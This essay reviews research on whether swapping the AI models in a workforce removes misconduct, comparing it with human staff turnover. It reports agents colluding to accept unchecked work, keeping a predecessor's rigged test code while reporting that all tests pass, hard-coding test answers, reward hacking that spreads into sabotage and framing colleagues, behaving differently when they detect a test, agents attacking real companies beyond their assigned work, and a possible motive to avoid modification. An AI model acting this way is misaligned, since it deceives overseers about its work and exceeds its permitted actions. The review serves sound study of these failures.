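Two of the 40 jobs are nearly identical. In both, the agent analyses experimental data, checks whether the results pass a statistical threshold and writes a report. The models broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission and in 4.5% when it was for renewing a government research grant. That difference is as large as the one between the best and worst models. It may be partly due to chance, since each figure comes from at most 24 runs and Li and colleagues picked out this pair because the results differed so much.

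*Workerville* (2026) tested the effect of working conditions more systematically, with six models in a simulated organization. Changing any one condition from good to bad increased all three measures of misbehaviour, by 21 to 48 percentage points.

Models respond differently to the same change. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) had six models play games in which one agent becomes the manager. When the manager's job came with a salary, five of the six traded private favours. Claude also did so without a salary, while GPT-4o, which is much older than today's models, never did. A test without the salary would therefore have missed most of the models that trade favours when the job pays, as the mixed view predicts. It's debatable whether trading favours counts as misconduct here, since Claude's groups also achieved the highest overall welfare.

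*Propensity Inference* (2026) varied whether the AI's goals conflicted with those of the humans it worked for. The conflict had an especially large effect on three Claude 4.5 models, which have since been superseded. In a simulated job buying computer chips, they almost never took unauthorized action without a conflict. But the study found nothing obviously sinister in the models' reasoning and suggests a harmless explanation: a stronger conflict gives a model more reason to ask the user what to do.

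Working in a team can also change how a model behaves. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) gave consulting and software tasks to single agents and to teams of agents. The teams did better on business goals but worse on ethics, and human raters also judged the teams' proposals less ethical. Single agents refused harmful work more often, which explains part of the difference, but the work they did produce was also less harmful.

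### Models trained to sell, win votes or get attention

So far, the target has appeared only in the model's instructions, but a firm can also train a model to meet a target, which changes the model itself. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another AI model played an audience of 20 people and chose between pairs of texts. El and Zou then trained the two models on the texts the audience preferred. In one variant, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

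The table shows how often their texts had each problem before and after that variant.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

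Populist rhetoric in campaigns also increased for both models, so behavior got worse in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media. The models had instructions to be truthful.

El and Zou's best-known figures are relative increases, which can sound alarming when the original rate was low. The 188.6% increase in disinformation, for example, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain increased deception by only 5.7%.

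Training Llama and Qwen for the same goal made them more alike in how much disinformation they produced on social media. Replacing Llama with Qwen would have cut disinformation by almost 80% before training, but by only 13% after it. In the sales task, Qwen kept more of its advantage. A firm that replaces a model trained to sell with an untrained one could undo the damage from training, but the damage might well return if the firm then trained the replacement for the same goal. Both models are small and dated, and El and Zou did not test larger ones.

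### Replacing one of two colluding agents

The closest AI equivalent to replacing staff is *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), which tested replacing the agents, removing the incentive to break a rule, and doing both at once. Two agents each check a piece of code for bugs, then decide whether to accept the other's work. They may accept it only after seeing the complete log, but the log is at least ten times too long for the messages they can send, so they are always required to reject. However, the agents earn points for correctly judging whether the other's work is sound, and accepting usually earns points.

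Without this reward, the two agents in a pair never both accepted each other's work without the log. With the reward, pairs started to do so, and Cahyono considers collusion established once they have both accepted twice. Cahyono then saved each pair's history and continued from it under different conditions. "Replacing" an agent meant erasing its memory, so a fresh copy of the same model took over. The table shows how often both agents accepted over the next five rounds.

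| | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward continues, nobody replaced** | 78% | 100% | 97% |
| **Reward continues, one agent replaced** | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| **Reward continues, both replaced** | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| **Reward stops, nobody replaced** | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| **Reward stops, one agent replaced** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Reward stops, both replaced** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

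The agents kept colluding after the reward stopped. Even when Cahyono told them that the reward had ended, both accepted in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds. The reward had started the behaviour, but the agents' memory of earlier rounds kept it going. Erasing only part of that memory, such as the past messages or the reasons for earlier decisions, usually didn't end it.

The zeros for replacing one agent are a little misleading, because collusion requires both agents to accept. The remaining agent still accepted in 73%, 99% and 56% of its decisions after the reward stopped. The new agent never accepted, so working with an agent that broke the rule wasn't enough to make it do the same.

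While the reward continued, two DeepSeek newcomers colluded as quickly as a newcomer paired with an experienced colluder. With Gemini and GPT-6 Luna, collusion returned faster when one of the agents was an experienced colluder. For Gemini, it returned within five rounds in 13 of 15 runs with an experienced colluder, compared with 4 of 15 runs with two newcomers. However, only Gemini newcomers became clearly more likely to accept when paired with an experienced colluder. For GPT-6 Luna, collusion probably returned sooner mainly because one of the two agents was already accepting.

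Collusion also returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model. How quickly it returned depended partly on the model, and DeepSeek newcomers joined in especially readily.

The most reliable solution was to make the rule possible to follow. When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs, those that had been colluding accepted only 2 of 135 planted pieces of faulty work.

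Accepting a summary when the full log can't arrive is minor misconduct at most, and Cahyono calls it a reasonable adaptation at first. The study also has a single author, relies mainly on one game and includes only pairs that had colluded within ten rewarded rounds, so its results may overstate how persistent collusion is in general.

### Taking over another model's work

Cahyono's newcomers started with no memory, but a new model often inherits its predecessor's messages and files. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the predecessor has cheated. The predecessor, a weaker model, had for example rigged a coding test or written a false record. The new model was supposed to check the work, repair it and tell the team.

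Wu and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 97% of the tasks when they did them from the start, but only 81% when they took over work that already contained a cheat. They failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and the cheat was still in the final code in 44 of those failures.

Often the new model noticed the cheat and kept it. In one task, the earlier model had added a line that returned a wrong answer so the code would pass a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 recognized that the test was wrong, but left the line in place and reported that all the tests passed. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and let the faulty test fail. When the cheat was kept, it stayed in the files after the model that wrote it had been replaced, much as a dishonest spreadsheet can stay in use after the manager who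 created it has left.

Showing the new model exactly what its predecessor had changed helped mainly with edited tests, which survived in 1 of 18 runs instead of 17. Code written to fool a test still survived in 16 of 24 runs, compared with 22 when the model wasn't shown the changes.

A model's good record in one kind of test may not carry over to another. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon both passed every test of reporting a teammate's misconduct, but Claude passed only 64% of the takeover tests, compared with 98% for Gemini. In Li and colleagues' tests, an earlier Claude Opus had the best record and an earlier Gemini one of the worst. The model versions and the tasks both differ, so either could explain the reversal. But a firm that relied on Li and colleagues' results alone could easily choose the wrong model for takeovers.

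### Conventions among copies of one model

Larger groups of agents can also develop habits that nobody gave them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 copies of one model played a naming game. In each turn, two agents each chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if they matched and losing points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its last five turns and did not know it was part of a group. Even so, every group settled on one letter, usually within about 15 rounds.

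Some letters became the group's convention more often than others, even with models whose agents showed no clear preference in their first choice. Testing a single agent therefore wouldn't have revealed which letter the group would adopt.

Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always chose a different letter, to see how many it would take to change an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. With one model, Llama 3.1, a group that started on the less favoured letter switched without any such agents. The exaggerated judgments in MacNeil and Sherif's dark room faded similarly.

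The study did not replace agents one at a time, as MacNeil and Sherif did. A convention would probably survive gradual replacement, at least for a while. In a version with two letters, Llama 3.1 agents that failed to match on their first turn switched letters 97% of the time, so a newcomer that guessed wrong would usually adopt the group's letter after one turn. But choosing a letter doesn't break any rules, and a harmful convention might be easier or harder to pass on. The four models tested, three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were also superseded long ago.

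### Did 700 agents influence one another?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's offices. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

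This looks like misconduct spreading between colleagues, but the same numbers could have arisen without any spread. The agents were much more alike than the members of any human workforce, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one internal research model was primarily responsible. If every copy of that model had a 58% chance of joining as soon as it learned of the opportunity, about 700 of 1,200 would join even if no copy's decision depended on what the others did.

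Selection and a shared environment could also explain part of the pattern. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and METR says the ones that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Those agents found one another because they were looking for similar things. METR's analysis covers only agents that took part in the exchange, so it has no comparison group of agents that had the same impossible tasks but no contact with others.

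However, there is other evidence of influence. The agents shared findings and assigned one another work, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. They recognized that the attack was outside their assigned work. METR attributes their decision to join partly to a belief that the group's research into cheating would be useful and partly to a general inclination to help their "peers". More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been in contact for several hours joined quickly.

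Communication clearly made the attack more capable, but it's harder to say how much it changed any agent's willingness to take part. A good test would give the same model the same impossible tasks, with no messages from other agents, and count how often it attempted a similar attack. METR couldn't make this comparison because it couldn't run the main model involved.

### Do simulated jobs predict conduct in real ones?

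The main objection to these experiments is that a simulated job may be a poor guide to a real one. Li and colleagues agree that their results can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave in actual use. They designed every job so that the target conflicted with a rule, and such conflicts may be rare in real work. Suppose an agent meets such a conflict in one task out of 200 and breaks the rule in 30% of those cases. It would misbehave in 0.15% of its tasks, or 15 times a day if it did 10,000 tasks a day.

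Simulations can also make models look better than they are. A model may be more careful if it suspects a test, and most of Li and colleagues' jobs would look suspicious to a person who knew what to look for. The jobs also leave out long-term memory and work with other agents, which may hide some misconduct. Cahyono's agents kept breaking a rule because of what they remembered, and teams of agents behaved less ethically than single agents.

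El and Zou checked one of their results by showing people a pitch from the trained Llama and one from the original. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This suggests that training on a simulated audience produces pitches that also appeal to real customers, but it doesn't show how often a model would deceive customers in an actual sales job.

The Hugging Face incident shows that misconduct in a test can harm a real company. But the agents were doing a hacking exercise with reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an agent that processes invoices would falsify one.

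The differences between models and between jobs are probably more reliable than the rates themselves, because each comparison uses the same tasks and judges. But they may not hold in a job unlike the test. A firm with many AI agents could check by replacing the model in a random half of them, keeping every instruction and target the same, and comparing customer complaints between the two halves over the next few months. None of these studies ran this experiment in a working business.

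## Which lessons from human turnover apply to replacing an AI workforce?

When Wells Fargo replaced bankers who couldn't meet their sales goals honestly, the new bankers couldn't either. The same can happen with an AI workforce if the agents' instructions or training give them a target they can't meet honestly, and if they would break a rule rather than report a failure. Many current models seem to meet the second condition. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the AI safety institute MIRI, finds that agents often hard-code the answers to automated tests of their work, sometimes despite instructions not to.

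In Li and colleagues' simulated jobs, violation rates under the same targets ranged from 0% to 63% across models. A bank that hires from the same labour market can expect its new staff to resemble its old staff on average, but a firm that changes models may get one that behaves very differently.

However, an honest model may not keep the job. If the target can't be met honestly, the model will miss it every day. A manager who looks only at sales will probably keep trying other models until one succeeds, and can end up with a dishonest model without wanting one.

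### A new checker for the same work

Rotating auditors doesn't change why managers want flattering accounts. Similarly, if an AI agent gets credit only for work that passes a check, replacing the checker doesn't change what the agent gains by getting bad work through. Auditors also have a conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them. An AI checker is less likely to have this conflict, since it earns no fee and loses no client by rejecting work. It would face similar pressure only if the firm rated or trained it on how much it approved.

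But a new AI checker may make the same mistakes as the old one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But when one model graded the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct.

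Buying the checker from a different developer may help less than a firm would expect. Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than two from different companies. In a larger set of 349 models, the difference was about seven points. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, so the best models from two developers may be less independent than they seem.

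### What the new agent reads

A spreadsheet designed to mislead can stay in use after the manager who created it leaves. Records may matter more for AI agents than for people, because a new agent may learn the job entirely from its instructions, its predecessor's memory and past work. A bad practice passes on this way only if the new agent treats what it reads as an example to follow and doesn't check whether it was right.

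*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents inherit a predecessor's drift from its goal. The agents managed a fictional hedge fund with instructions to maximize profit, but messages during the simulation pressed them to favor companies with low emissions. GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, drifted from the goal over the course of 30 steps. Newer models stuck to the goal when they ran the fund from the start. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini and could see its record, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. In a related test, several models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the wrong shares they had inherited.

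Buying greener shares against instructions is minor misconduct, and all the takeovers in the main test started from a single GPT-4o-mini record. Still, the models' good conduct when working alone poorly predicted what they did after a takeover. Errors in an agent's own memory can spread too. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), researchers added errors to an agent's stored examples, and its performance fell sharply within 500 tasks. If the agent also stores the flawed work it produces, the errors can affect later tasks.

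In the turnover model, if a whole staff leaves before the recruits arrive, misconduct falls to *a*, the share of newcomers who misbehave unprompted. Replacing an AI model also removes every colleague at once, but the new agents can still copy some misconduct from the records. If *r* is the strength of copying from records alone, the share after a complete swap is *a* + *rm*, where *m* is the share before it. For AI agents, it's better to read *a* and *m* as shares of tasks than of agents, since copies of one model may all behave alike.

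The table uses the earlier invented figures, with misconduct starting at 30% and *a* at 1%, and assumes that each new model inherits the last one's files.

| Copying from records (*r*) | After one swap | After two swaps | After three swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 9% | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 28% | 26.2% | 24.6% |

Clearing the files at the first swap would reduce misconduct to 1% whatever *r* is, though the firm might also lose useful records such as customer histories. Clearing them would help much less if *a* were high. When Cahyono erased both agents' memories but kept the reward, one of the three models went back to colluding in most rounds.

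### A new model and new rules together

When firms install a new model, they may also rewrite the instructions, add tools and tighten monitoring. Making these changes together makes it hard to tell what the model swap itself achieved, as with Georgia's police reforms.

An experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows how large the confusion could be. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security exercises because the exercises had mistakenly been left connected to the internet. Researchers reran one incident from points after Claude Opus 4.7 had found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. The model acted against the company in about 69% of reruns. That fell to about 23% when the company's system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when a message from the operator prohibited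 access. If Anthropic had added that message and changed the model at the same time, almost any new model would have seemed to fix the problem completely.

### A thousand copies, one choice

Suppose one in ten job applicants would cheat under a certain quota, and so would one in ten of the available AI models. A firm that hires 1,000 people will get about 100 who would cheat, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. A firm that picks a model at random and runs 1,000 copies has a 90% chance that none would cheat and a 10% chance that all would. The expected number is the same, but the second firm takes a much bigger risk. It can also do much better than the first if it has a good way to choose a model.

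Statisticians often measure this loss of independence with the formula

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of agents and *ρ* is how strongly the conduct of any two of them is correlated. If 1,000 copies always behave alike, *ρ* is 1 and they count as one independent observation. If *ρ* is 0.5 they count as about two, and if it is 0.1 they count as about ten. Copies of a model don't always act alike, because they get different tasks and there is some randomness in their output. In the Hugging Face attack, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

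If misconduct continues after a bank replaces 1,000 people, there is strong reason to suspect the job, because 1,000 different people have now done it. Misconduct that continues after a model swap is weaker evidence against the job, because even a thousand copies of the new model amount to only one newcomer. The copies can provide good evidence about how that model behaves in that job, but little about how other models would.

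### Successors with the same ancestry

A new AI model may resemble its predecessor because the developer built both from the same base model or trained one on the other's output.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that one model can pick up another's traits from training data that never mentions them, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They keep only the numbers and train a "student" model on them. The student sometimes becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

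This depends on a shared base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer between different base models. A Qwen model chose cats 2.0% of the time before training on numbers from an OLMo model with a preference for cats, and 1.2% of the time afterward.

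A tendency to cheat can pass from one model to another in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher model to cheat in a chess game that it could win only by hacking, for example by overwriting the position on the board. They then trained a student model from the same base model on number sequences the teacher had produced. The student tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before this training. Students trained on an unsteered teacher's numbers tried to hack in at most 7.3% of games. But the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next piece of text, which contain much more information than the text alone.

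Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. In the open models they tested, it disappeared when they updated all of a model's weights instead of training a small add-on. It also usually weakened or disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing. A replacement that only reads its predecessor's files shouldn't inherit traits by this route. The risk is greater if a firm trains a new copy of the same base model on the predecessor's best work, even if the firm first removes every dishonest example.

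Models built on different base models can still have a lot in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data, similar designs and similar training on human feedback as possible reasons. But models that make similar forecasting errors won't necessarily break the same rules.

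### When training turns an incentive into a habit

When a developer trains a model to earn rewards, as El and Zou did with sales, the effect can remain after the rewards end, whereas a broker on commission may stop churning accounts when the commission ends.

The effect can also spread beyond the rewarded task. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of models that learned in training to cheat on coding tasks, which is known as reward hacking. For example, a model might make a program exit before any test could run, so that it appeared to pass. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), these models went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. But when the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated on the coding tasks without becoming more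 broadly misaligned. The rewarded act was the same in both cases, so the wider change seems to have depended on whether the model had learned to see itself as breaking a rule.

Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that cheating was often the only way to pass. Models that learned to cheat also behaved worse in other simulations, one of which gave them a chance to frame a human colleague. As before, describing the cheating as acceptable prevented this. Golechha, Black and Bloom ran similar experiments at the UK's AI Security Institute on other open models, reported in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models consistently learned to cheat, but wider misconduct was inconsistent. In one of the worst cases, a model framed its colleague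 65% of the time, but its average rate of misconduct across all the tests was only about 13%.

Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the harm by first training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as useful to developers. When they questioned the model afterwards, its answers reflected that view, even under pressure. Yet after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models not trained on the documents. Interviewing a new model about its values may therefore reveal little about how further training will change it.

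This makes it harder to say whether a problem lies in the person or in the institution. For a firm that uses the model, a habit from training belongs to the model, so replacing the model removes it. But the habit came from the developer's training process, and the developer's next model may have it too. A firm that upgrades to the same developer's latest model is like a police department that replaces its officers with new graduates of the same academy. Training can improve, though. Anthropic found that its more recent models were less prone to the biased reasoning that played a part in its incidents, and thinks changes in training may be responsible, although it couldn't identify a single root cause.

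### Does dismissal deter other agents?

Dismissing a broker removes him from the firm and may also deter his colleagues, but only if they hear about it and have something to lose. Retiring one AI model does not by itself change the others. AI agents have no wages or careers, so they lack the future earnings that keep people honest in Tirole's model. They also have no bonus to gain, so any reason they have to cheat must come from their instructions, their training or what they read.

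Some models might still act to avoid replacement. OpenAI describes "reward-seeking", in which a model acts on what it believes its grader will reward, and notes that one possible motive is to avoid modification. If a model had that motive, a threat to replace it might improve its conduct only when it expected to be checked.

The threat of replacement may affect the developer more than the model, because the developer has revenue to lose. A large customer that cancels its contract over misconduct gives the developer a reason to fix the next model. Meanwhile, other customers continue to use the current model, which behaves as it did before.

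### Running the same case again

Researchers can roughly test the effect of replacing an AI model by rerunning an incident with a different one, which is impossible with the bankers at Wells Fargo. Anthropic restarted three of its incidents just before a harmful step and let other models take the next turn. In the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, that model held back in about 23% of reruns, while two newer models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, held back in about 85% and 100%.

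In another incident, the newer Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time. So an upgrade that would have prevented one incident might not have helped in another.

These reruns start from another model's actions and cover only one turn, so Anthropic also built a simulation of the exercise that each model could do from the beginning. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs there, compared with about 30% for each of the two newer models.

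The main weakness of such tests is that a model may recognize them. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better in a real system, or they might excuse harmful actions there with the same claim, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, although METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

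### An AI sales team with the same quota and files

Suppose an insurer has 100 AI agents selling policies, all copies of one model. Each has a quota of 50 policies a day but can sell only 40 honestly, so it sells the other ten by exaggerating what they cover. The insurer then replaces the model but keeps the quota, the instructions and the files, which include transcripts of the old agents' most successful sales.

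| After the swap | What the insurer would learn | What it still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| **Misleading sales stay at about 20%** | This replacement was not enough | Whether the cause is the quota, the files or a similarity between the two models |
| **They fall and total sales hold up** | The new model misleads fewer customers at this quota | Whether it is more honest or just better at selling |
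| **They fall and total sales fall too** | The new model doesn't fill the gap by misleading customers | Whether it is unwilling to mislead them or bad at it |
| **They rise** | The swap made things worse | Whether the new model is less honest, worse at selling or quicker to copy the old transcripts |
| **They fall, then rise again** | The first results were a poor guide | Whether the agents picked up the practice from the files or honest sales became harder to make |

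A difference in ability can look like a difference in honesty. Suppose the new model is as willing as the old one to mislead customers when it would otherwise miss its quota, but can sell 48 policies a day honestly. It then needs only two misleading sales to reach 50, so the share of sales that are misleading falls from 20% to 4%. If the insurer responds to these good results by raising the quota to 60, the new model will need 12 misleading sales, and the share will return to 20%.

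A model's ability also affects whether its misconduct is detected. If the insurer counts complaints instead of reading the conversations, a more persuasive model may appear more honest because fewer customers realize that it misled them. Some customers won't find out until they make a claim, so many complaints in the first months after the swap will be about the old model.

The insurer could learn more by running both models at once and assigning customers to them at random. Half of each model's agents would get the old files, and half would get files without the past sales transcripts. Within each half, some agents would have a quota they could meet honestly, and others a quota 25% above what their model could sell honestly. If both models misled customers only under the higher quota, the quota would be the main cause. If the new model misled customers only when it had the old transcripts,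 the insurer should remove them before it replaces another model. The experiment would cover only two models, and a third might respond differently to the same quota and files.
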